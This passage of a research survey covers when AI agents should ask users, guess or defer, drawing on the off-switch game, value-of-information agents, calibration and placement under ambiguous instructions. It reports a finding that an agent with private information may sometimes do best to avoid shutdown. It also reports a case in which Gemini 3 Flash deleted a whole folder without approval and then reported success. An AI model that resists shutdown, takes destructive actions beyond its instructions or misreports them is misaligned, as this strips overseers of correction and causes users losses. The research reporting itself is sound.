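π′(U) measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The positive term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The negative term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

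Waiting loses no value in the game, but a user who has to check a shopping cart loses d, so handing back is worthwhile only if Δ exceeds d. Making the agent exaggerate its doubts isn't a good solution either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that forcing it to defer more often lost more value when it had more actions to choose from.

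The game also assumes that the human sees everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent with private information may sometimes do best to avoid shutdown, even when helping a perfectly rational person. Similarly, a user can't properly judge a request to overwrite a file if the agent knows it is the only copy but the approval screen doesn't mention it.

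### When a mistake cannot be repaired

The cost formula covers one task at a time, but small risks accumulate. An agent with a 0.1% chance of an irreparable mistake on each task has a 63% chance of making at least one in 1,000 tasks. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore studies the chance that an agent gets through a whole series of decisions without such a mistake.

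Plaut and colleagues study an agent that sees a new situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving the whole series. *Regret* is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. They wanted both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as the series grows longer.

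One proof shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help in an ever smaller share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides situations into many small groups, so that the right action in one group gives no clue to the right action in another. Because the agent asks so few questions, it never asks about most of the groups and has to guess. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and there are enough wrong guesses to make catastrophe almost certain.

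An agent can achieve both goals under two further assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must be regular enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn, and an action that the mentor recommends in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one. The agent then mostly follows the policies that have agreed best with the mentor. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and whenever the mentor has not yet chosen the planned action in a similar enough situation. An office agent built this way might file the twelfth monthly report without asking but ask about the first legal contract.

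The proof guarantees only slow progress towards independence. If n numbers describe each situation, the main term in the bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls in proportion to T^(−1/(4n + 2)) after T rounds. Halving that term takes 64 times as many rounds when n is 1 and about four trillion times as many when n is 10. A real agent might do much better than the bound, but the rule itself is more useful to a designer. The agent asks when a situation is unfamiliar and doesn't need to estimate p or L. It does need a good measure of similarity and a mentor who is almost always safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use the agent at all.

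In that model, the agent's actions don't affect how it is judged later, so the model can't represent an agent that cancels a flight and then has fewer options. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions have permanent effects. It also gives an algorithm whose average regret and rate of questions both approach zero.

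### Putting a value on questions

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built a language-model agent that estimates what each question is worth. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and writes a few yes-no or multiple-choice questions. For each question it predicts the possible answers and how they would change its beliefs. The value of a question q is

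VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, V(b) is the expected value of the best action under the current beliefs b, and b_y are the beliefs after answer y. The agent asks the most valuable question if it is worth more than c, then repeats the calculation. Otherwise it acts. It can't hand the task back.

Tests of the value-of-information method used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. One test mixed two guessing games, in which the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point or diagnose one of 15 diseases for 10 points. In one example, 0.05 points were deducted for each question. An agent that stopped at 90% confidence in both games, regardless of the stakes, kept asking about the animal until question 17. The value-of-information agent stopped at question 8, when it was only 55% confident but already right.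 In the diagnosis game, the confidence-based agent stopped at question 9 with a wrong answer, while the value-of-information agent continued to question 13 and got it right.

Dong and colleagues report that their agent matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions. When choosing flights based on a user's past choices, GPT-4.1 earned an average reward of 0.36 after 1.49 questions, the same as when it always asked four. The advantage was smaller in a shopping test where requests were missing details. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 0.60, the same as with the best confidence threshold. With a penalty of 0.05, it scored 0.52, slightly less than the 0.54 it scored without asking anything.

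The method also struggled when the penalty for asking was high. In the mixed guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. Another set of results for the same setup gives a much smaller lead, 4.05 against 3.79. With a penalty of 0.20, the agent scored −0.96, while one that never asked scored 0. It evidently overestimated the value of the answers, because under the formula an agent stops asking when the penalty is too high.

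*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user corrects the agent after it acts. Its agent, REVOIR, compares the value of asking first with the value of acting, seeing the user's reaction and trying again. The researchers tested it on ambiguous factual questions with a small Llama model. When users could correct answers instead of having to accept them as final, the total number of questions and corrections fell for REVOIR and rose for every other method. By the same logic, an agent can save a new draft in a likely folder and let the user object, but it should ask before overwriting the old one.

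On simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's unstated preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning would help an ordinary agent decide when to ask. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions when its reasoning effort was set above low, and seems to have spent the extra effort on improving its answer. All the users were simulated, so it is still unclear how well REVOIR estimates real users' patience and habits.

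### A robot that acts, asks or learns

A robot may know which endpoint the user wants but be unable to reach it, in which case asking about the user's preferences doesn't help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that distinguishes this case from an ambiguous instruction.

The robot's control program proposes ten sequences of movements, and a learned simulator predicts where each would lead. One model describes the predicted outcomes in words. Another compares them with the instruction and assigns a probability to each outcome and to "none of the above". As in KnowNo, conformal prediction then narrows the options. The robot acts if one outcome remains and asks the user if several options do. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to guide the arm and uses the demonstration to improve its control.

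The model that judges the outcomes can be overconfident. Suppose the user says to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", and all ten sequences put it in the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model tends to choose that hole. Yuan and colleagues instead have it list what the user might mean, give each meaning a probability, and judge the outcomes under each one. This accounts for the possibility that the user is left-handed. None of the ten sequences would suit a left-handed user, so "none of the above" gets a higher score.

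The robot's task was to place a cup in one of two bins. The test used 80 calibration cases and an 85% target, and the table shows results for 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions.

| System | Successes, clear | Successes, ambiguous | Wrong actions, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated judge | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Calibrated judge with questions | 17 | 13 | 2 |
| Same, after learning from corrections | 18 | 16 | 4 |

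Asking questions made little difference when the instruction was clear. When it was ambiguous, the calibrated robot made far fewer wrong moves, partly because it correctly asked for physical help in five trials. Learning from the corrections raised the success rate further, but the robot also stopped asking for help and made two more mistakes. With only 20 trials in each group, these differences are rough estimates.

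The robot also needed less physical help than the alternatives. A person controlled it for about 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10% when the person watched and intervened at will. But the system never estimates L. It applies the same threshold whether the cup is empty or full of hot coffee, and the user can make it more careful only by lowering the error allowance for everything.

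### When the estimates are wrong

All of this depends on good values for p and L, which the agent usually has to estimate itself. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted a success rate of 77%. Matsnev also found that stated confidence exceeded actual success with all three methods he compared. He suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has already settled on. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that tuning a model on human preferences can also make it more overconfident.

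These figures concern success at whole tasks, but they show how overconfidence could affect the choice. Suppose an agent estimates p at 0.77 when the true value is 0.22. If L is 10 and the other losses are as before, the agent still asks, because both values are below the 0.88 threshold. If L is 4, the threshold drops to 0.73 and the agent guesses. It expects to lose 0.92 but loses 3.12 on average, compared with 1.08 if it had asked. Misjudging L can lead to a larger loss. An agent that correctly estimates p at 0.95 but mistakes an L of 200 for 10 will guess, with an expected loss of 10, five times the loss from handing back.

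One remedy is to calibrate the agent's confidence against its record. If guesses it rated at 0.95 were right 70% of the time, the program can replace 0.95 with 0.7. Matsnev considers this correction necessary before anyone treats the scores as probabilities, though the raw scores can still rank cases by certainty. The prompt used to get the confidence score also matters. Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by telling the model to look for bugs in the work.

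Developers can also train agents for calibration. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent when its stated confidence matches the result. In two text-based environments, a small model learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without getting worse at the tasks. It did not clearly learn to tell its good attempts at a task from its bad ones, and a trial in the WebShop store was inconclusive.

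Calibration isn't enough. An agent that guesses right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but it will treat clear and unclear instructions alike when the stakes are the same. When a wrong guess could cause a serious loss, the agent's confidence also has to be more precise than anyone can easily check. In the overwriting example, the agent should guess only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 300 similar guesses without an error, and few users will have seen that many.

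### Fixed rules for high-loss actions

For actions like these, a designer can require approval every time, however confident the agent is. Liu and colleagues recorded a failure in which Gemini 3 Flash, since superseded, was told to archive one file and then permanently delete everything in the documents folder. It deleted everything without asking, including the archive it had just made, and reported success. The model may well have been confident that it had understood the instruction, but a rule requiring approval to delete a whole folder would still have stopped it.

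*CASEL* (2026) combines estimates with rules. It multiplies a calibrated probability of error by the severity of the consequences, much like (1 − p)L, and prevents the agent from acting directly if the result is too high. Each tool has a fixed basic severity, which the agent doesn't judge itself, based on facts such as whether the tool can change data, transfer money or reach sensitive information. A further factor, with an upper limit, reflects the number of records, the amount of money or the cost of reversing the action. *CASEL* treats reversibility separately, as a limit on the available responses. For instance, the agent can try out a reversible change in an isolated copy, but not an irreversible commitment.

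*POLAR* (2026) goes further and looks up relations between tools to score how far the agent can undo an action. An action scores highly if another tool exactly reverses it, lower if another tool only compensates for it at some loss, and zero if it irreversibly uses something up or has effects outside the system. The baseline asks a language model to label each call reversible or irreversible, so it still relies on the model's own judgement.

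Rules of this kind sometimes interrupt the user unnecessarily. If a wrong guess would lose 200 minutes and the agent is 99.5% likely to be right, guessing loses 1 minute on average and handing back takes 2, so the rule wastes a minute. But if the true probability is 95%, guessing loses 10 minutes on average, so the rule saves 8. If those are the only two possibilities, the rule saves time overall as long as the probability is 95% in more than one case in nine. Somebody also has to classify the actions correctly, because a mistake in the rules affects every run.

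Users may make a similar distinction. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that high stakes alone did not make them distrust the agent and want to confirm its actions, but irreversible actions that other people could see seemed to. The tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't separate the effects of irreversibility and visibility.

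## Acting on a best guess

When an instruction doesn't specify an endpoint, an agent that guesses has to infer it from other clues. To decide where to save a monthly report, it can consider which folder holds similar files, where people generally keep reports, where this user saved the last one, and how the user has organized the disk. These clues can conflict, as when eleven old reports are in a shared folder but the two latest are on the desktop.

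People also have mixed reasons for where they put things. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025), a study of household arrangements, proposes four: spatial practicality, habitual convenience, semantic coherence and commonsense appropriateness. Roughly, a pan goes on a certain shelf because it fits there, because the cook always reaches for it there, because the other pans are there, or because most people would put it there. An agent can judge where most people would put the pan without knowing the cook, but it has to learn the cook's habits from the cook's history.

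### Convention and past choices

Convention alone is a weak guide to where a particular person wants things put. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 96 written tidying scenarios, each with two to five places to put things. When a version of GPT-3 was given only the objects and the places, its choices were sensible, but it put only 45.6% of new objects where the user wanted them. Choosing at random would have been right roughly 30% of the time.

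A few examples from the user raised accuracy to 91.2%. The user might say that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer and black shirts go in the closet. The model sums this up as a rule, that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, and then applies it to new objects. Accuracy was 78.5% without this step and 97.5% when people wrote the rules.

A real robot using this method put away 85.0% of 240 objects. For every object the camera found, the language model chose a place that suited the classifier's label. The failures came from other steps. The overhead camera missed 7.5% of the objects, the classifier mislabelled 4.5% of the rest, and 3.8% of the movements failed.

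Later tests are harder. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, built APOLLO, which trains a small model for each user and room on five earlier arrangements. The model represents each object and surface as a list of numbers, and scores surface s for object x by

score(x, s) = E(x) · v(s) + b(s)

where E(x) represents the object, v(s) combines the surface with the objects already on it and a summary of the room, and b(s) is a learned allowance for surfaces this user favours. A mug scores highly on a shelf of cups if the user has kept such things together before. The program turns the scores into probabilities and looks at the gap between the top two. If the gap is wide it places the object, and if it is narrow it passes the decision to a large language model.

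On a benchmark with 72 users and single pieces of furniture, APOLLO placed 61% of objects correctly, compared with 59% for a language model working alone and 44% for a variant of TidyBot. The TidyBot variant was at a disadvantage because it was given only one earlier arrangement, picked at random. APOLLO's lead over the language model is small, but APOLLO is much faster because it sent only 23% of the objects to the language model.

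The second benchmark used whole rooms and let the robot leave an object unplaced, because some users don't want everything put away. APOLLO was right about 25% of the objects that belonged somewhere and 47% of those it should have left alone. The language model alone got 30% and 22%, so it tended to place objects it should have left alone. A language model also invented the users in this test, and the placement models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, are old, so the figures may not hold for real households or current models.

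Past choices can also depend on the time of day. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes methods that learn how objects move through a household's daily routine. A mug may belong by the coffee machine in the morning and in the dishwasher at night. An agent that averages over the whole day would miss this pattern.

### What the user's surroundings reveal

An agent can learn from people's past choices even if nobody recorded them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged the places they use to suit themselves. In its main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been moving about the room for some time, and the vase is still whole. If she hadn't cared about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot should go round it.

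Their method, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past*, describes what Alice might want by a set of weights θ on features such as the number of broken vases. It then works out how probable the present state s₀ would be if she had wanted that:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

The sum runs over every past sequence τ of states and actions that ends in s₀. The method assumes Alice usually, but not always, takes the better action. It looks for the weights that make the present state most probable, then adds them to the weights for the task she set.

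The same reasoning works for files. Suppose a user has two folders, and all 12 past reports are in one of them. This would be certain if the user always picked that folder, but would have only a 1 in 4,096 chance if the user picked at random each time. The agent therefore has strong evidence of a preference, unless the word processor saves there by default, since the pattern may then reflect the software. Shah and colleagues have to assume that the robot knows how its environment behaves because otherwise it can't tell what the person did from what would have happened anyway.

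Shah and colleagues compared their method with two cautious rules in small simulated rooms. One rule penalised any change to the features of the starting state. The other, *relative reachability*, penalised actions that made other states harder to reach. Both protected the vase, but in a room with a moving toy train, the first rule led the robot to break the train to keep it in one place. In another room, the train ran on batteries, one of which was already gone. Shah and colleagues' robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and put in the last battery. Both cautious rules treated using up the battery as damage, so the train stopped unless the instructions rewarded keeping it going.

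The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot broke it. Similarly, old files that the user hasn't deleted may be valuable, or the user may never have opened the folder. The robot avoided the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because some of the routes it considered went past the vase.

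The state of a place also seems to be better evidence of what to leave alone than of what to do next. In one test, a robot saw two apples in a basket and inferred without instructions that it should pick more. But when it assumed that Alice had been there much longer than she had, it concluded that she couldn't care much about apples, or she would have picked more. The same mistake didn't stop it from inferring what to avoid. Shah and colleagues also doubt that a robot should take up a task it has inferred, because it might do that task instead of the one it was given.

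The original algorithm had to consider every possible past, so it was feasible only in very small environments. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead used learned models to simulate a person's actions backwards. From a single state, the system could reproduce a skill in a physics simulator.

### From words to points

A robot told to put a cup on the table still has to choose a point on the table. *Composing Pick-and-Place Tasks By Grounding Language* (2021) turns the instruction into a map that gives a probability for each pixel of the camera image. The network that produces the map comes from *Learning Object Placements For Relational Instructions by Hallucinating Scene Representations* (Mees, Emek and colleagues, 2020). There are no correct maps to train it on, so its training relies on a second network. The program inserts the object's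 features into a representation of the scene at some point, and the second network classifies the resulting spatial relation. If it classifies the object as left of the bowl, that point becomes more probable for "left of the bowl".

"On the table" can leave open both which table and where on it. *Language as a Sensor* (2026) handles the two separately. Its purpose is to find things, such as a backpack that someone says is on the table, but the same sum works for putting things down:

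p(x) = Σ P(table i) × p(x | table i)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user means the dining table and a 40% chance that they mean a side table three metres away. The robot should choose a point on the dining table. If it averaged the two positions, weighted by probability, it would aim 1.2 metres from the middle of the dining table, quite possibly over bare floor.

The size of an error therefore matters less than whether it crosses a boundary. A cup placed 20 centimetres off centre on a large table stays on the table, but with the same error at the edge it falls and breaks. Suppose a drone delivers parcels to a customer whose fence borders a neighbour's garden, and its sideways error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a metre. If the drone aims 1.5 metres from the fence on the customer's side, about 0.1% of parcels land in the neighbour's garden. If it aims 25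 centimetres from the fence, 31% do. When a customer says "by the fence", the drone should aim well inside the acceptable area, even if a point closer to the fence fits the words better.

Ride-hailing apps also have to deal with unclear endpoints. According to Uber's *Building a smoother experience from pickup to dropoff*, riders' pins may land in the middle of the street on millions of trips a day, and the driver has to guess which side the rider is on. A pin that is off by a few metres can leave the rider on the wrong side of the street.

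The robot's choice of place can also change when the user rephrases the request. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tested world-action models, which predict how a scene will change as well as how the robot should move. When told directly to put a cube to the left of a bowl, one model, Nano, got it there at some point in all eight runs, though the cube was still there at the end of only two. When the instruction mentioned the bowl first, Nano never got the cube there. For "behind the bowl", it never succeeded with the direct wording but succeeded seven times with the other. Differences this large are unlikely to be chance, even with only eight runs.

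### Free space and reach

A point can fit the instruction and still be unusable. In robot trials described in *Interactive and Incremental Learning of Spatial Object Relations from Human Demonstrations* (2023), the robot could not use some positions because it would have hit other objects on the table. The obvious remedy is to set the probability of every blocked or unsafe point to zero and redistribute that probability among the remaining points. If dishes cover most of a dining table, for example, the robot uses the clear corner.

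This works within one table, but the robot shouldn't do it across two. If the dining table is full, the same calculation moves all the probability to the side table, even though a full dining table is only weak evidence that the user meant the side table. The robot would do better to ask, because it has learned that its guess is impossible.

*A Multimodal Classifier Generative Adversarial Network for Carry and Place Tasks*, an early study by Magassouba, Sugiura and Kawai (2018), dealt with instructions that name no place, such as "Put away the milk and cereal". They wanted to avoid a dialogue, which they note could take over a minute. They took 1,282 depth images of 37 areas on tables, desks, shelves and in drawers, with varying amounts of clutter, and paired each image with an instruction. A robotics expert graded every pair. The top grade meant that the robot could easily reach the area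 and that there was enough space, and the lowest meant that obstacles would prevent it from putting the object down. Areas above about 0.8 metres or below 0.6 metres got lower grades because the robot had trouble reaching them.

Their network had to predict the grade. It was right about 60% of the time with only the instruction, and about as often with only the image. With both, plus a sentence on what the robot was holding, average accuracy was 84–86%, and the best version reached 87.5%. The robot would use only areas in the top two grades, so confusing those two does no harm. Accuracy could exceed 95% if those mix-ups aren't counted as errors.

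The grades reflect only whether the robot could put the milk in an area and whether that area matches any furniture the instruction mentions. A clear desk could therefore score as well as a kitchen shelf, even if nobody would want the milk there. TidyBot later took the user's preferences into account but assumed the drawer had room. A household robot has to put things where they fit and where the user wants them.

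### Where a robotaxi stops

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, makes a guess of this kind on nearly every trip. The rider's pin marks a point, and the car has to find a safe and legal place to stop near it. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in the United States, tells riders that its cars choose the spots they can navigate best, which may differ from those a human driver would pick. The car may be unable to stop at the exact spot because of road closures, heavy traffic, building work, pedestrians, parked cars, or rules against stopping at bus stops and red kerbs. If the rider has to walk, the app gives an estimated time and directions.

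Riders can change the choice in several ways. If other pickup spots are available, Waymo shows an "Adjust" box on the map, which the rider can tap to choose one. According to Waymo's *Hailing your trip*, riders can also move the pickup or drop-off point during the ride. A setting described in Waymo's *Accessibility features* makes the car pull up on the rider's side of the street, although the rider may still have to walk a few minutes. Capital One's *A Guide to Using Waymo Taxis* mentions a "Pull Over" button, which makes the car stop at the next safe place.

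The "Adjust" box lets riders correct the guess by choosing from a list of spots the system has prepared, so they don't need to know the parking rules. Uber riders have more freedom and can drag the pin anywhere, even after booking, except into zones where the app blocks pickups.

Changing the guess too often also causes trouble. InsideEVs' *‘Completely Drove Straight Past Us’* describes a rider whose Waymo changed its pickup point four times late at night. Each new point may have been better for the car, but a rider already heading to the old one has to turn round. One story doesn't show how common this is. Still, once an agent has told someone its guess, it should change that guess only if the gain outweighs the trouble of following the change.

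### Files, quantities and product variants

Software agents usually have plenty of evidence about where a file should go. If a folder contains reports for August, September and October, named in the same pattern, the November report very likely belongs there under a matching name. The agent should give recent files more weight than old ones, or it may choose an archive folder because most of the reports are in it.

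Nearby documents can also be out of date. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes a purchasing task in which an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol, a model since superseded, had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could meet a delivery deadline it hadn't been told. A search returned six documents, which included the one with the binding deadline only if the search succeeded. The others were decoys, such as drafts, superseded versions and requirements for other purchases, so an agent that accepted the first deadline it found would be guessing without knowing it.

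An agent can best guess quantities from the user's order history, but it again has to account for some mistakes being worse than others. Suppose a household bought two bags of coffee in six of its last ten orders and one bag in the other four. Placing a second order for a missing bag takes two minutes, and returning an unwanted bag takes ten. Ordering two bags would waste an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes of the household's time, compared with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 minutes for ordering one. The agent should therefore order one bag, even though the household more often wants two.

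Product variants are easy to miss because a shop's page often opens with one size and colour already selected. An agent that clicks "Buy Now" straight away buys that variant. The prompt in *Clearing the Fog* (2026) therefore requires the agent to click the available attribute buttons before it buys. For the first six steps, the agent has to reject any product that doesn't match perfectly. From the seventh step, it has to buy the best imperfect match it has found. That makes sense in a test that scores purchases, but many real customers would rather the agent bought nothing than the wrong product.

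A purchase often depends on several unstated details. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), the requirements are spread over the shopper's message, a saved profile and the answers to follow-up questions, and a product that misses one of them counts as completely wrong. Small chances of error on each detail add up, as they do in the search questions with three ambiguities. *ShoppingComp* (2025) finds that errors in inferring unstated requirements are a dominant cause of failure for shopping agents and carry over into later stages, including safety.

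Shopping agents are still unreliable. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the agents failed nearly half the time in a test by the payments company Visa. Bad guesses are only one possible cause of such failures.

A language model's guess about what shoppers want may also be a poor substitute for evidence about the user. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) had agents play customers using Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. The agents put a product in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions, but chose different products than the people who did the same tasks.

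An agent may guess at facts it could look up. In an example from *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), a shopper wanted a *Star Wars* shirt for under $50, and neither of the two search results showed a price. The agent chose the Walmart result because of "typical Walmart pricing". An agent can reasonably use convention to guess a preference that nobody has stated, but this agent could probably have found the price by clicking on the result.

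### When looking things up has a cost

Agents look up less information when each request costs money, and the drop is much larger when their instructions are vague. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, reports an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. They tested eight language models in Tool-Lab, a simulated shop where a model has to request each piece of product information separately, and recorded how often the models chose the coffee with the lowest price by weight. The instructions either asked clearly for the lowest price by weight or were vaguer, and each request for information was either free or carried a simulated cost of $10.

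| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 94% | 83% |
| Vague | 89% | 29% |

The inspection cost reduced the share by 11 percentage points when the goal was specific and by 60 points when it was vague. With the vague goal and costly inspection, the models often failed to request the package weight. Without it, a 340-gram bag for $9 looks cheaper than a one-kilogram bag for $20, but the smaller bag comes to about $26 a kilogram. The models also often left out the cents, which the shop listed separately from the dollars. When Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in a single field, models could still omit the weight.

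The 29% reflects more than bad shopping. Paying $10 to save a few dollars on coffee would be foolish, and a vague goal gives the model more room to decide that the lowest unit price isn't worth the cost. Real assistants don't charge users $10 a look, but they do have limits on time and steps, which could have a similar effect. The user would see only a plausible bag of coffee, with no sign that the agent had never checked its weight.

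*Paying to Know* (2026) applies the value of information to product data, so that an agent stops looking when the next fact is worth less than its price or the trouble of interrupting a person. It is hard to determine which facts the agent already has. If the model is wrongly sure that two bags weigh the same, for example, it will assign no value to checking.

The shop can also influence a guess by how it presents a product. Developers can test for this with ABxLab, a tool from the MIT Media Lab. It intercepts a web page before the agent sees it, changes a price or rating or adds a nudge, and records what the agent chooses. The lab has used it in over 80,000 experiments on 17 agents. If changing only the nudge changes the choice, the agent's guess depends partly on the seller's presentation.

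### Making a wrong guess easier to fix

The agent can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess. When several endpoints are about equally likely, it should choose the one the user can most easily undo, such as a new file beside the old one, one bag instead of two, or a parcel left on the porch instead of dropped over a locked gate. Above all, it should not overwrite anything on a guess. If the new report has to take the old one's name, the agent can first save a copy of the old version under another name.

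Reversibility can't be the only test. In the battery example, the rules that prevented irreversible changes also prevented one that Alice wanted. An office agent following the same rules would never replace a file, so the user would accumulate versions of the report and might send a client the wrong one. Caution is most useful when the evidence about what the user wants is balanced. If the user has replaced the old report every month for a year, the agent should replace it again and keep a backup.

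The agent should also state its assumption where the user will see it. For example, its reply could open with "Saved in Finance/Reports, next to October's. October's report is unchanged." The user can read that in a few seconds, but it would be almost useless on line 140 of a log. The message should come with a quick way to correct a wrong guess, such as a button that moves the file to the desktop. Waymo's app shows the rider the pickup spot and offers others where it can.

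When a message about the guess is useful depends on whether the agent's final action can be undone. If the agent saves a report in the wrong folder, a message afterwards still helps because the report can be moved, but a message about leaving a parcel by the back door helps only before the drone releases it.

### If nobody reads the assumption

Stating an assumption helps only if the user reads it, and people skip much of what software shows them. Even users who see a guess may not check it. The customer whose parcel ended up in his pool, for example, had accepted the drop-off spot that Amazon preselected.

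Let r be the probability that the user reads the note in time, and k the effort of correcting the mistake. With p and L as before, the expected loss from a disclosed guess is

(1 − p) × [rk + (1 − r)L]

In the earlier example of a report with an unclear folder, the agent's guess has a 0.7 chance of being right (p), and a wrong guess that goes uncorrected loses the user 10 minutes (L). If a correction takes one minute (k), the expected loss is 0.3 minutes when the user always reads the agent's note about its guess, 1.65 when they read it half the time, and 3 when they never do. Asking took 1.2 minutes, so guessing and leaving a note is better only if the user reads more than two-thirds of the notes. If the agent has overwritten the only copy of a report, k is about as large as L, so reading the note hardly helps.

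The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on disclosure for anything serious. It doesn't count against reversible guesses, because an old file the agent left alone is safe whether or not anyone reads the note. An unread note can also still help later, if the user searches for where the report went.

The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* points out that rules on advertising, loans and food labels assume a person is looking at the information, which may no longer be true when an agent does the shopping. If a cheap bag of coffee comes with a monthly subscription, the seller may have properly disclosed the subscription to an agent that never told the buyer. The agent's note may then be the only disclosure the buyer sees, so it has to include any terms the buyer would object to.

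An agent can raise r by mentioning only the assumptions that would change the result in a way the user minds, since a list of 15 is easy to ignore. It can also state the assumption somewhere the user has to look anyway. Waymo's riders have to look at the map to find the car, so they are likely to notice where it plans to stop. For a report, the agent can put the assumption in the file name, as in "November report (October exchange rates)".

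The agent also shouldn't treat silence as agreement. Before emailing the report to a client, for example, it needs some sign that the user has seen the guess, because a guess that was easy to undo becomes permanent once the email is sent.

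## Asking the right question

An agent that decides to ask still has to choose a question. Suppose a customer has told a delivery drone to leave a parcel "by the door", and sometimes has a neighbour take parcels in. The drone could ask which side of the house the customer means, suggest one door, or list every possible door. These questions differ in how far they narrow down the endpoint, how much harm they prevent, and how easily the customer can answer them.

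### Expected information gain

The usual way to compare questions is by *expected information gain*, which is how much a question reduces the agent's uncertainty, averaged over the possible answers. The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If the agent gives the possible endpoints probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = Σ pᵢ × log₂(1/pᵢ)

This is zero when the agent is certain, 1 bit for two equally likely endpoints and 2 bits for four.

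Say the drone gives a probability of 0.4 to the customer's front door, 0.3 to the customer's back door, 0.2 to the neighbour's back door and 0.1 to the neighbour's front door. The entropy is then about 1.85 bits. The expected information gain of a question q is

EIG(q) = H − Σ P(a) × Hₐ

where P(a) is the probability of answer a, and Hₐ is the entropy that remains after it.

"Front or back?" separates the first and last spots from the middle two, and the two answers are equally likely. After "front", the probability is 0.8 for the customer's door and 0.2 for the neighbour's, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. After "back", the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, which leaves 0.97 bits. The average is 0.85 bits, 1 bit less than before the question. The answer also raises the drone's chance of guessing correctly from 40% to 70%, because the drone can pick the customer's front door after "front"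 and the customer's back door after "back".

A yes-or-no question yields at most 1 bit of information, and only when both answers are equally likely. "Is it the neighbour's front door?" yields 0.47 bits, because the answer is very probably no. Asking the customer to choose from a list of all four doors yields the full 1.85 bits, but the customer has to read the list.

### When fewer bits are better

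Information gain ignores how bad each mistake would be. If the parcel is at the wrong door of the right house, the customer loses perhaps a minute walking round. If it is at the wrong house, they may lose 20 minutes finding it and getting it back. With these losses, the questions compare as follows:

| Question | Bits gained | Chance of a right guess | Expected loss afterwards (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
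| None | 0 | 40% | 6.3 |
| Front or back? | 1.00 | 70% | 6.0 |
| Your house or next door? | 0.88 | 60% | 0.4 |
| Which of these four doors? | 1.85 | 100% | 0 |

"Front or back?" gives the drone more bits of information than "your house or next door?" and leads to more correct guesses, but it saves only 0.3 minutes because the drone may still go to the wrong house. The drone shouldn't ask it if answering takes the customer a minute. "Your house or next door?" saves 5.9 minutes. The full list saves another 0.4 minutes, so it is the better choice only if the customer needs less than 0.4 minutes longer to answer.

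Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches by building a version of their REVOIR agent that maximised information gain instead of value. They tested both on ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini. The information-gain version and another version that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold answered about as accurately as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The extra questions evidently reduced uncertainty about things that made little difference to the answer.

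### Finding questions by sampling solutions

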